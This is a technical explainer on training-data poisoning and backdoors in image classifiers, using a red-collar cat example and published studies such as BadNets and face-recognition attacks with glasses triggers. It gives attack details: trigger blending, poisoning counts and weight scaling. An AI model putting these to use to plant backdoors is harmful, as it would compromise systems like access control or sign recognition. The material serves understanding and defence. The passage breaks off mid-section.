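# Training-data poisoning of image classifiers and why it is hard to detect

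## How an image classifier learns from labels and how the labels can be poisoned

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog". To train a modern classifier, a developer collects many pictures, has people label them, and runs an algorithm that adjusts the program until its answers agree with the labels. In training-data poisoning, an attacker alters a small part of the pictures or labels to change what the classifier learns, often in a way that affects its answers only for pictures the attacker chooses. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first known poisoning attack, on software that recognised computer worms, to 2006, and the first attack that planted a hidden rule in an image classifier to 2017.

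### Learning from labelled pictures

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of whole numbers between 0 and 255. A colour picture of 800 by 600 pixels has three numbers for each pixel (red, green and blue), or 1.44 million in all, and all of them can change when the camera moves. A programmer can write down the steps for sorting a list, but there is no obvious set of steps for recognising a cat (Krishna, 2026, *Lecture 2*). Developers therefore train an algorithm on examples labelled with the right answer, which is called supervised learning.

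The simplest learned classifier is a weighted sum. Krishna's worked example uses a picture of four pixels, with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The class "cat" has a weight for each pixel, in this case 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0. The classifier multiplies each pixel by its weight, adds the results, and then adds a constant called the bias (here 1.1), which gives a cat score of −96.8. The weights for "dog" give the same picture a score of 437.9. The classifier chooses the class with the higher score, so it labels the picture "dog".

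If the label is "cat", these weights are bad, and the loss measures how bad. A common method turns the scores into probabilities and takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability on the labelled class. A probability of 99% gives a loss of about 0.01, 50% gives 0.69, and 1% gives 4.6. For each weight, the algorithm computes whether a tiny increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. In the four-pixel picture, raising the second cat weight from −0.5 to −0.4 raises the cat score by 23.1, because that pixel has the value 231. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review of the field, compare the weights to knobs. A typical system has hundreds of millions of them, and the algorithm adjusts them after each small batch of pictures until the average loss stops falling.

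This procedure does not check whether a label is correct. The loss falls when the classifier's answer matches the label, so training on a photograph of a cat labelled "dog" adjusts the weights to make "dog" a more likely answer for that image, just as it would for a correctly labelled photograph of a dog.

One weighted sum per class is too crude for real photographs. LeCun and colleagues give the example of the Samoyed, a white dog that resembles a wolf. Two Samoyeds in different poses may have very different pixels, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose against the same background may have very similar ones. A deep network copes by stacking layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer below, adds a bias, and passes the result through a simple function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The number that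 comes out is the unit's activation for that picture. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2019), in *BadNets*, write this as

aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

where aᵢ is the list of activations at layer i, wᵢ and bᵢ are that layer's weights and biases, φ is the simple function, and a₀ is the picture itself.

A picture's representation at a given layer is the list of activations there, which is the network's internal description of the picture. Units in the first layer typically respond to edges, those in the next to arrangements of edges, and later ones to parts of objects. The network learns these features during training, without an engineer designing them. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) uses a 32-layer network for its poisoning experiments, and the last representation before the answer is a list of just 64 numbers.

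In a program that a person wrote, a rule is a line of text. If someone slipped in a line such as "if the collar is red, answer dog", a colleague could read it and delete it. A trained network has no such line. Gu and colleagues write that an attacker would ideally add a second network that recognises red collars and overrules the first. But the user has usually fixed the number and size of the layers in advance, so the attacker has to find weights that make a single network do both jobs. The collar rule is then stored among the same millions of numbers that the network uses to tell cats' ears from dogs' ears.

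After training, the developer tests the network on a held-out test set of labelled pictures that were not used in training. A network that had only memorised its training pictures would do badly on this set.

### A data set with red collars

For example, a developer might want to train a classifier to tell cats from dogs, using 10,000 photographs of each. In 105 of the cat photographs, the cat wears a red collar. A dishonest labeller marks 100 of those 105 photographs as "dog".

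| Photographs | Number | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 10,000 | dog |
| Cats without a red collar | 9,895 | cat |
| Cats with a red collar, mislabelled | 100 | dog |
| Cats with a red collar, correctly labelled | 5 | cat |

Each of the 100 mislabelled photographs is a poisoned example, and its label is a rogue label. The poisoning rate is the poisoned share of the training set, here 100 in 20,000, or 0.5%. The red collar is the trigger, the property meant to produce the answer the attacker wants. That answer, "dog", is the target class, and "cat" is the source class, the class of the pictures the attacker wants misclassified. If the attack works, the network learns a backdoor (some papers say "trojan"), a rule that gives the answer "dog" for cats in red collars and leaves all other answers unchanged.

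This data set is an illustration, not a published experiment, but published sources describe similar examples. An open textbook from eCampusOntario describes pictures of cats with a small patch added and the label "dog". *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022) uses objects already in the photographs, as a collar would be; one of its examples relabels every table with a pencil on it as "chair". *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes the most similar method, in which the attacker picks a feature that some training pictures already have, such as a cloudy sky, and falsifies the labels of only those pictures.

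Although only 0.5% of all the labels are poisoned, 95% of the labels on cats in red collars are wrong. Wenger and colleagues write the quantity that training minimises as the loss on the clean pictures plus the loss on the poisoned ones. If a network assigns 99% probability to the true animal in every photograph, each of the 100 poisoned pictures adds about 4.6 to the loss, or 460 together, while each of the other 19,900 adds about 0.01, or 200 together. The poisoned pictures therefore account for roughly 70% of the total. If the network switches to 99% "dog" whenever a cat wears a red collar, the total falls from about 660 to about 224.

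Of that remainder, 23 comes from the five collared cats that kept their correct label. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* points out that pictures like these, which have the feature but not the false label, weaken the pattern by contradicting it, so the ideal trigger is just rare enough for the attacker to relabel every picture that has it. Any dogs in red collars strengthen the pattern, since they are already labeled "dog".

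The arithmetic shows that learning to use the collar would lower the network's loss, but training may not have that result. A large network could also lower its loss by memorising each of the 100 photographs, including the sofas and carpets, and it would then still label a new cat in a red collar "cat". Only a test on new pictures can distinguish these outcomes.

### Measuring whether the attack worked

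Such a test measures clean accuracy and attack success rate, and an attacker wants both to be high. Clean accuracy is the share of test pictures without the trigger that the network classifies correctly. If the developer holds back 2,000 photographs without red collars and the network gets 1,940 right, clean accuracy is 97%. Attack success rate is the share of pictures with the trigger that the network classifies as the attacker intended. If the network labels 180 out of 200 new photographs of cats in red collars as "dog", the attack success rate is 90%.

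The success rate may include ordinary mistakes that the attack didn't cause. Dey and Islam trained a network on correct labels and then added their trigger to test pictures. The network still classified 6.1% of the dogs as cats, but only 0.1% of the trucks as deer, since networks sometimes confuse dogs with cats even without poisoning. If a similar rate held for cats mistaken for dogs, about 12 of the 200 collared cats would have been classified as dogs without any attack.

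The choice of which pictures to count also matters. Dey and Islam count only pictures from the source class, while the formal definition in the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the whole test set. The difference is modest with ten classes but large with two. If 1,000 cats and 1,000 dogs all wear red collars, an unpoisoned network will answer "dog" about half the time, because half of the animals are dogs. The count for the red-collar example should therefore include only cats.

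*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* also distinguishes the attack's success rate on pictures that naturally contain the trigger from its success rate on pictures the attacker has altered to contain it. If the trigger is a red collar, a photo of a cat wearing one counts toward the natural rate, and a photo with the collar painted in afterwards counts toward the manual rate. The two rates may differ.

### Poisoning and adversarial examples

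Poisoning is easy to confuse with a better-known attack, the adversarial example, which is a picture that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that an honestly trained network misclassifies it. One difference is that poisoning happens during training, while attackers use adversarial examples afterwards. A trained network in effect divides all possible pictures into regions, such as "cat" and "dog". *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) explains that a backdoor attack moves the boundary between such regions, whereas an adversarial example exploits the boundary where it already lies.

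Bagdasaryan and colleagues call backdoors that depend on editing pixels strictly weaker than adversarial examples, because the attacker has to tamper with both the model's training and the picture to achieve what editing the picture alone would. That seems a little too harsh. Gu and colleagues, who trained a road-sign classifier to misread stop signs bearing a sticker, note that a backdoor attacker can choose any trigger, including an inconspicuous one. Without a backdoor, the attacker has to use whatever pattern happens to fool the network.

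Poisoning is much more useful to an attacker who can't alter the picture being classified. A University of Maryland page on poisoning uses the example of a security gate with face recognition, where staff can tell people to take off hats and sunglasses. Bagdasaryan and colleagues imagine someone who wants cars to read a certain advertisement as a stop sign and who, without a backdoor, would have to alter hundreds of billboards. The red collar is a trigger for what they call a semantic backdoor. Any cat that happens to wear one activates it, even when the attacker isn't there. NIST's taxonomy describes backdoor attacks as requiring control over both the training data and the test data, which is too narrow to cover triggers that occur naturally.

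Besides backdoor poisoning, NIST lists availability poisoning, which makes a classifier worse overall, and targeted poisoning, which changes its answer for a few particular pictures, such as those of one specific cat, with or without its collar.

### What the attacker controls

Poisoning experiments differ widely in what the attacker can change. The dishonest labeller of cat photographs controls only some of the labels. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, give crowd-sourcing as a reason to study this case. ImageNet, a widely used collection, has more than 14 million pictures that paid workers labelled by hand through an online marketplace, and honest workers make enough mistakes that a colluding group's false labels could go unnoticed. Many researchers had assumed that a developer was safe from backdoors if the pictures had not been altered. Jha and colleagues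 changed 2% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard set with 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. Their backdoor attack succeeded 99.4% of the time, while clean accuracy fell by 1.8 percentage points.

Other attackers control some of the pictures but not the labels. In an easy method described on the University of Maryland page, the attacker leaves a doctored picture on the web, waits for a program that gathers training data to collect it, and lets an expert label it. Researchers call this clean-label poisoning because the label is correct, so the attack has to work through the picture alone. In many experiments, the attacker can alter both pictures and labels.

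The most powerful attacker runs the training itself. Gu and colleagues considered companies that pay an outside provider to train a network, or that download a finished one. Such a provider can add examples, change the settings of the learning algorithm, or set the weights by hand. Bagdasaryan and colleagues studied an intermediate case, federated learning, in which thousands of phones each train a copy of a shared model and send back their changes. In a test with 80,000 participants, an attacker who controlled the training on 8 of them reached a 50% success rate, while one who could only poison data needed 400 participants to do the same. The model predicted words rather than classifying images, but the result suggests how much control over training can help an attacker.

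A result about one of these attackers may therefore not hold for another. A search for doctored pictures will find nothing if the attacker changed only labels, and correcting every label by hand will not remove doctored pictures that were already labelled correctly. Abbasi and colleagues note that direct edits to the weights may leave no clear sign in the training data, so even a perfect audit of the data could miss them. Results that favour the attacker may also fail to carry over. A proof that a certain backdoor is undetectable may assume that the attacker sets the weights, which someone who can only mislabel photographs cannot do.

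## Accidental label errors and deliberate ones

The effect of wrong labels depends mostly on where they fall, and much less on their number or on whether anyone intended them. In the red-collar example, 100 wrong labels among 20,000 (0.5%) were enough to affect the network. Many ordinary data sets have a higher share of wrong labels, yet networks trained on them usually work well. Researchers have even trained useful networks on data in which nearly every label was random.

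### How many labels are wrong by accident

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined the test sets of ten standard collections, six of them image collections. An algorithm flagged examples whose labels looked doubtful. Five paid workers then judged each flagged example (or a sample, in two very large collections), and a label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. On average, 3.3% of labels were wrong. The rate was 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 0.54% for CIFAR-10, 5.8% for ImageNet and 10.1% for QuickDraw, a set of sketches. These are minimum figures, because the workers did not see the errors that the algorithm missed.

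Newer estimates for ImageNet are about twice as high. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, had seven trained annotators relabel its 50,000 validation pictures, which researchers normally use as a test set. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of pictures that show nothing from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, calculated 11.1% from the same annotations and 15.7% from an older relabelling. The two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of pictures, so some of these errors are disputes about what a picture shows. For CIFAR-10, where about 50 people voted on each picture, Guo's figure is 0.8%.

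These figures all describe test images, and Volkov and colleagues make no claim about ImageNet's training set. But if training labels are even roughly as unreliable, deliberately false labels making up 0.5% of the total would not stand out among the accidental errors.

### Training on mostly random labels

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues tested how much random label error a network can tolerate. They kept every correctly labelled picture and added copies with labels drawn at random. With 100 random labels for every correct one, a four-layer network still classified 91% of MNIST test digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, a 101-layer network reached 85% with ten random labels for every correct one. On ImageNet, with five random labels for every correct one, an 18-layer network's top five answers included the right class about 70% of the time.

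Random labels are sometimes right by chance. With ten classes, 100 random labels include about ten of each class. Adding one correct label gives each digit its true label about 11 times in 101 and each wrong label about 10 times. Rolnick and colleagues suggest that the wrong labels push the weights in different directions and roughly cancel out, while the small surplus of correct labels adds up. In another test, they used 20 random labels for each correct one and made some wrong classes more common than others. Accuracy stayed high until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the right one.

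Their experiment added random labels without removing correct ones, which made the task easier. Even so, a network needed about 2,000 correct MNIST labels to reach 90% accuracy when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, instead replaced correct CIFAR-10 labels with random ones, and errors on test pictures rose steadily with the share replaced. In *Training Convolutional Networks with Noisy Labels* (2014), an ordinary network coped with up to 30% flipped labels but performed much worse beyond that.

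At the rates found in real data sets, random errors do little harm. In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025), accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 95.30% to 95.11% when the training data had ten wrong labels for every 100 correct ones. These results don't show that classifiers are safe against an attacker, and Rolnick and colleagues say that they studied only errors that nobody had chosen deliberately.

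### Where the errors fall

The arithmetic of the loss shows why the choice matters. Suppose a network treats *n* pictures alike, and *k* of them have the label "dog". If it gives each of them a probability *p* of being a dog, its total loss on the group is

L(p) = −k ln p − (n − k) ln(1 − p)

This is the cross-entropy loss described in the previous section. It is lowest where its slope is zero, at k/p = (n − k)/(1 − p), which gives *p* = k/n. The best prediction for a group is therefore the share of each label within that group.

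The table shows the results of applying this rule when 100 false "dog" labels are scattered at random over the 10,000 cats and when they are placed on cats in red collars.

| Placement of the 100 errors | Group | "Dog" labels in the group | Best probability of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered over all cats | Cats without a red collar | about 99 of 9,895 | 1% |
| Scattered over all cats | Cats with a red collar | about 1 of 105 | 1% |
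| Placed on cats in red collars | Cats without a red collar | 0 of 9,895 | 0% |
| Placed on cats in red collars | Cats with a red collar | 100 of 105 | 95% |

Scattered errors leave the probability of "cat" at about 99% for every kind of cat, so the network's answer does not change. When the same 100 errors all fall on the collared cats, they outnumber the correct labels there by 20 to 1. Since a classifier gives the answer with the highest probability, 53 false labels among the 105 collared cats would be enough to change its answer for that group to "dog". Changing its answer for cats as a whole would take more than 5,000.

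The same rule explains the MNIST result, where the true class gets about 10.9% of the labels and each wrong class about 9.9%. That small lead is enough for the classifier to answer correctly.

Accidental errors can also cluster between similar classes. Northcutt and colleagues note that a labeller is more likely to mistake a tiger for a cheetah than for a CD player, and found that most of the errors they confirmed were systematic in this way. On the mislabelled test pictures, larger networks predicted the original wrong labels more often than smaller networks did, and the corrected labels less often. Presumably the training labels contained the same kinds of mistake and the larger networks had learned them. Consistent accidental errors can therefore have much the same effect on a classifier as an attack.

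### Whether the network can pick out the group

The calculation assumes that the network can tell collared cats from other cats. If it could not detect collars, it would have to treat all 10,000 cats alike, and its best output for each would be a 1% probability of "dog", regardless of which cats were mislabeled.

In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) sorted CIFAR-10 pictures into two classes, animals and objects, and labeled 30% of the cats "object". This made only about 3% of all labels wrong. They then trained a network until it matched every training label. On new pictures, it classified roughly 30% of cats as objects, even though no label had identified which animals were cats. The wrong labels had little effect on how it classified other animals.

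This result differs slightly from the calculation above. A network that always gave the more probable answer would have called all the cats animals, because 70% of their labels were "animal". The trained network instead called about 70% of them animals, matching the proportion in the labels. Nakkiran and Bansal proved that a much simpler method, which copies the label of the most similar training picture, also reproduces the label proportions. If the collar network behaved in the same way, it would call about 95% of new collared cats dogs, rather than all of them.

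The effect disappeared when the network could not pick out the cats. A simpler type of network, which confuses cats with dogs even after training on correct labels, also made errors on other images. The effect also disappeared when the researchers stopped training early, before the network had fitted the false labels.

Nakkiran and Bansal call a grouping of pictures "distinguishable" if the same kind of network, trained on the same number of pictures with the group names as labels, can identify a new picture's group with an error rate of at most ε. They conjecture that the share of each answer within such groups will match the share of each label, also to within ε.

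For a small group, ε has to be very small. Cats in red collars make up about 0.5% of the example data set, so a network that could not detect collars could output "not a collared cat" for every image and be right 99.5% of the time. That network would satisfy the definition with ε at about 0.5%, and labeling every collared cat as a cat would then be consistent with the conjecture. The conjecture therefore makes the attack plausible but does not guarantee that a network will learn a trigger this rare.

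### How an exception fits alongside a general rule

Large networks can memorize labels that don't fit any pattern. Zhang and colleagues gave all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures random labels, and a network with about 1.6 million weights learned every one of them. On new pictures it did no better than chance, since there was no pattern to learn. When only some of the labels were random, networks still fitted the whole training set and also learned what they could from the correct labels.

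*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a reason why useful networks memorise at all. A class such as "bird" is a mixture of many subgroups (different species, seen close up, in foliage or in the sky), and many of these are rare. If a training set has one picture of an unusual bird, the network may need to memorise its label to recognise others like it. A single example isn't enough to distinguish a rare but genuine case from a mistake, so the network must memorise some mistakes to learn the genuine cases. This does not apply to a wrong label on a typical cat, because thousands of similar pictures show what the label should be.

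Feldman measures memorisation of a training picture as the probability that a network gives the picture its label after training on the full set, minus that probability after training without the picture. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated this for ImageNet by training 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the pictures. About 32% of the pictures scored 0.3 or higher, and these were a mix of unusual examples and mislabelled ones. Removing all of them lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. A training method that did not learn exceptions would therefore be less accurate on unpoisoned data.

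This measure also separates the two ways of fitting the rogue labels. If a network memorises 100 scattered errors, each error depends on its own picture, and removing that picture from the training data would restore the answer "cat". Removing one rogue picture changes almost nothing if the network has learned a collar rule, because it can learn the same rule from the other 99. Memorised errors also carry over poorly to new pictures. In *Memorization in image classification* (2026), networks that had perfectly memorised the same random labels still differed substantially on pictures they had not seen.

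A network's general rule doesn't seem to depend on its memorised errors. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes an ImageNet experiment with 10% random labels, in which penalising memorisation made the network fit fewer of the wrong labels while still fitting the correct ones. Such a penalty probably wouldn't remove a collar rule, since a network can learn that rule without memorising any single picture.

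The evidence on which labels a network learns first is mixed. According to *ChronoSelect* (2025), Arpit and colleagues showed in 2017 that networks first learn simple patterns from correctly labelled data and fit wrong labels later. But Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found that small networks trained on arithmetic fitted the wrong labels faster than the correct ones. Those networks still formed a general rule internally, but because they had also fitted the wrong labels, their answers only partly reflected it.

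### Poisoning before 2017

Early research on poisoning mostly concerned programs simpler than deep networks, and much of it studied attacks meant to make them perform worse overall. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes an attack on SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam. The attacker sends messages containing a whole dictionary. The filter's owner correctly labels them as spam, and the filter then starts to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. With 101 such messages in a training set of 10,000, the filter misdirected so much legitimate mail that it would have been useless to most users. The attack messages made up only 1% of the training set, but they were very long. At 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail.

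Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, showed that one carefully designed training example can greatly increase a classifier's errors. A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary that depends mainly on the training examples closest to it. The researchers trained these machines on 100 pictures to tell apart pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1. They took a picture of one digit, gave it the other digit's label, and repeatedly adjusted its pixels in whatever direction most increased the machine's errors on a separate set of pictures. Adding this picture to the training data raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, far more than flipping the label alone did. The attacker had to know the training data and the learning algorithm, which the researchers concede is generally unrealistic.

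Attackers can do more damage by choosing which labels to flip. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes a 2011 experiment in which well-chosen flips harmed even support vector machines trained to resist bad data.

An attack on overall accuracy is hard to hide because the victim sees the program failing. Nelson and colleagues also tried a targeted attack on a spam filter, which could leave other mail arriving as usual. In their scenario, a contractor wants to stop a customer from receiving a competitor's bid, so the contractor sends the customer spam full of words that the bid is likely to contain. With 300 of these messages added to an inbox of 5,000, guessing 30% of the words in a legitimate email was enough to change how the filter classified 60% of the target emails.

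The red-collar attack falls between these two types because it affects a group of pictures, rather than all pictures or a fixed list of them. *Fragile Giants* (2024) uses the term "subpopulation poisoning" for an attack on a whole group of examples. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020), the attacker adds mislabelled examples from one group to the training set. If that group is distinct enough, the program can learn the wrong label for it without changing its answers for anything else. With a backdoor, the attacker can also bring new pictures into the group, for example by putting a red collar on a cat.

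## Backdoors taught by mislabelled pictures

A red collar on a new cat changes the network's answer only if the network has learned to respond to the collar rather than memorised the 100 mislabelled photographs. In most experiments published since 2017, networks learned the trigger, sometimes from fewer than 100 pictures.

### How a backdoor forms

The poisoned pictures have a trigger and a false label in common. With *n* clean pictures and *m* poisoned ones, training looks for the weights θ that minimise

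L(θ) = Σᵢ ℓ(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ) + Σⱼ ℓ(θ, x′ⱼ, yₜ)

The first sum is the loss on the clean pictures xᵢ with their true labels yᵢ. The second is the loss on the poisoned pictures x′ⱼ, which all have the target label yₜ. A network can make both sums small only if it detects the trigger.

A backdoor requires very little change to the network. Suppose a network gives a typical cat a cat score of 6 and a dog score of 2, and one of its units has an activation of 1 when there is a red collar and 0 otherwise. If the weight from that unit to the dog score is 10, a cat with a red collar gets a dog score of 12, and the network labels it a dog. The unit adds nothing for cats without red collars, so their scores stay at 6 and 2.

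Training tends to find this solution because few correctly labelled pictures counteract the mislabelled ones on the weight from the collar unit. A picture labelled "dog" pushes the dog score up in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of "dog" that the network currently gives it. A picture labelled "cat" pushes the score down in proportion to *p*. Suppose the network can tell cats from dogs but does not yet use collars, so it gives every cat a 1% probability of being a dog. The 100 mislabelled cats push up the weight from a unit that responds to all cats with a total force of 100 × 0.99 = 99, and the 9,900 correctly labelled cats cancel this by pushing down with 9,900 × 0.01 = 99. The weight from the collar unit gets the same upward push, but only the five correctly labelled cats with collars push it down, with a force of 5 × 0.01 = 0.05. The collar weight therefore grows while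 the weight from the general cat unit stays roughly the same.

This calculation assumes that some unit already responds to red collars. In a deep network, training can create such a unit, because it also adjusts the earlier layers. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) calculates how much this helps an attacker. In its model, the pictures are random points scattered around two centres, one for each class. The attacker takes a share π of one class, moves each point a distance α in a fixed direction (the trigger), and flips its label.

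When a share π of the training examples is poisoned with a trigger of strength α, a linear classifier, which cannot form new features, tilts towards the trigger by an amount proportional to πα. A triggered test point lies a further distance α in that direction, so the attack's effect is proportional to πα². A classifier that can adapt a feature to the data forms a trigger detector, and the effect is proportional to πα⁴. For the same effect with 100 times fewer poisoned examples, an attacker therefore needs a trigger ten times as strong against the linear classifier, but only about 3.2 times as strong against the one that learns features. In both cases, the change in clean accuracy is proportional to π² when π is small, so halving the poisoned share cuts the change to about a quarter.

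The proof assumes that the learned feature aligns with the trigger as closely as possible. When Seddik and Seddik trained the feature instead, its overlap with the trigger reached 60% to 95% of the maximum. They also trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. At every poisoning rate, networks that could learn features needed a weaker trigger than networks with frozen features.

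A developer watching the training loss would probably see nothing odd. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, trained models on photographs of faces and found that the loss on clean pictures fell in much the same way with and without a backdoor. The learning rates (which set the size of each adjustment to the weights) that worked well for the clean pictures also worked for planting the backdoor.

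### BadNets: digits and road signs

In work first presented in 2017, Gu and colleagues asked whether an attacker could add a backdoor to a network by changing only its weights. They started with an ordinary four-layer network that classified 99.5% of MNIST test digits correctly. One trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner of the image, and another was a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. They checked that this corner was dark in every clean image, so no ordinary digit could set off the backdoor.

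The researchers poisoned the training set by adding copies of randomly chosen training pictures, each with the trigger and a false label. In one version, they labelled triggered copies of one digit as another, such as 1s as 5s. They tested this on all 90 pairs of digits with a one-pixel trigger. For every pair, the error rate on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained without the poisoned data, and the poisoned network gave at least 99.91% of triggered digits the label the attacker had chosen.

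In the all-to-all attack, the false label was always the next digit up, so a triggered 3 became a "4" and a triggered 7 became an "8". This rule is harder to learn because the network has to recognise the digit before it can give the false label. A single unit that raises one score, like the collar unit above, would not be enough. The backdoored network's average error on clean digits was 0.48%, against 0.50% for the network trained without poisoned images. It failed to give the attacker's label on only 0.56% of triggered digits.

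Gu and colleagues report that the attack succeeds even when only 10% of the training pictures are poisoned, the lowest rate they plotted, though that is still a lot of pictures. In some cases they also had to change the learning algorithm's settings before training would work, which a dishonest labeller could not do.

Their second experiment used 8,612 pictures of US road signs, taken from cars, and a network that first finds the signs in a picture and then classifies them as stop signs, speed limits or warnings. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about as big as a Post-it note would be on the sign. The researchers digitally pasted them onto stop signs and labelled the altered signs as speed limits.

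| Network | Clean accuracy | Triggered stop signs classified as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | n/a |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

The networks with the yellow square and flower triggers lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on clean images. The network with the bomb trigger lost 2.9 points, unevenly across the three classes, although Gu and colleagues put the loss at less than one point.

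In another version of the attack, training images of signs with a yellow square got random wrong labels. The poisoned network then classified only 1.3% of signs with the square correctly. A network trained without poisoned images classified 82.0% of the same signs correctly, compared with 90.0% of clean signs, so the square reduced accuracy a little even without a backdoor.

To test the attack with a real object, the researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence, although its training data contained only digitally added yellow squares. They tested only one sign, so the result doesn't establish a success rate for real stickers.

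They also tested whether the backdoor would still work after someone adapted the network to a new task. Developers often download a trained network, keep its early layers, and retrain only the last few on their own pictures, which is called transfer learning. The researchers retrained the last three layers from scratch on clean pictures of Swedish signs in five classes. The new network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, compared with 72.7% for a network adapted from one without the backdoor. On signs with the yellow square, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the other network. The retraining had not changed the units in the earlier layers that responded to the trigger.

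The 25% drop given in the paper's abstract comes from a stronger attack, in which the researchers multiplied the weights feeding the trigger units by 20 before releasing the US network. Accuracy then fell to 45.1% on triggered Swedish signs, about 25 points below the honest network, and to 68.3% on clean signs. Even the stronger attack only made the Swedish network less accurate and did not let the attacker choose its answers.

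### Faces and glasses

Also in 2017, Chen, Liu and colleagues studied a much weaker attacker in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. This attacker does not know the network's design, cannot see the training data, and can only add a few labelled pictures to it. In their scenario, a company replaces staff badges with face recognition, and an insider wants the system to mistake other people for a particular employee.

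The training data consisted of about 600,000 pictures of 1,283 people, taken from YouTube videos. The researchers pasted an image of a pair of glasses onto other people's faces and labelled the results with the target person's name. With a medium-sized pair of purple sunglasses, 57 poisoned pictures were enough for a success rate of around 90%. The researchers counted an answer as a success only if the network gave it a probability above 85%. Accuracy on clean pictures was between 97.5% and 98.0%, compared with 97.83% without poisoning. Glasses of a different design did not trigger the backdoor.

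These 57 pictures were about 0.01% of the training set, which makes the attack look more surprising than it is. The data set had about 470 pictures per person on average, so the poisoned ones would make up roughly 11% of the pictures labelled with a typical target's name. They were also presumably almost the only pictures with those particular glasses. By the argument about group shares in the previous section, that matters more than their share of the whole set.

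An even smaller attack worked when the trigger was a single photograph. Chen and colleagues made five copies of a photograph of a face, changed each pixel value by at most 5 (out of 255), and labelled the copies with another person's name. In all ten repetitions, the network trained on them gave that name to every new noisy copy of the photograph. This backdoor is much narrower than the glasses backdoor, since it only has to cover near-copies of one picture.

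The researchers also tried to hide the trigger from anyone who looked through the training data. They blended it into each picture with the formula

x′ = αk + (1 − α)x

where *x* is the original picture, *k* is the trigger and α sets how visible the trigger is. An attacker can use a low α in the training pictures and a higher one later, when setting off the backdoor. With a pattern of random coloured dots at α = 0.2 in training and 0.5 in use, 115 poisoned pictures gave a success rate of 97.4%.

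The choice of trigger made a large difference. When the glasses were faint in the training pictures (α = 0.2) and fully visible in use, 57 pictures of the purple sunglasses still gave the attack a success rate of over 90%. With large black-framed reading glasses, the same number of pictures gave only 7%, and the attack needed about ten times as many to match the sunglasses. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because the sunglasses cover more of the area around the eyes.

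Real glasses gave mixed results. The researchers photographed five friends from five angles, in sunglasses and in reading glasses. For each person, they trained a model on the other four people's photographs and some digitally edited pictures. With the sunglasses, 40 poisoned pictures were enough for a 100% success rate on two people, but 200 were not enough for the other three. The reading glasses were harder still. With 80 poisoned pictures, the attack worked on every person from at least one of the five angles, a success rate of at least 20%.

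The researchers repeated the digital attacks on a network that someone else had already trained on clean faces, and retrained only its last layer on the poisoned data. The faint purple sunglasses became much harder to teach, and the attack now needed 1,154 poisoned pictures to reach 95%. This fits the theory of Seddik and Seddik, since a network with frozen early layers cannot build a new trigger detector. But the random dots became easier to teach, with 11 pictures enough for 99.9%, presumably because the frozen layers already responded strongly to that pattern.

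### Ordinary objects as triggers

The closest published match to a cat wearing a collar is a 2020 study by Wenger and colleagues, who photographed people wearing objects on their faces. They took 3,205 pictures of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors. The volunteers wore no trigger in 535 of the pictures and one of seven objects in the other 2,670: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, a temporary tattoo in outline, a filled-in tattoo, white tape, a bandana or clip-on earrings. The researchers did not edit the triggers into the photographs, so their angle, lighting and size varied naturally.

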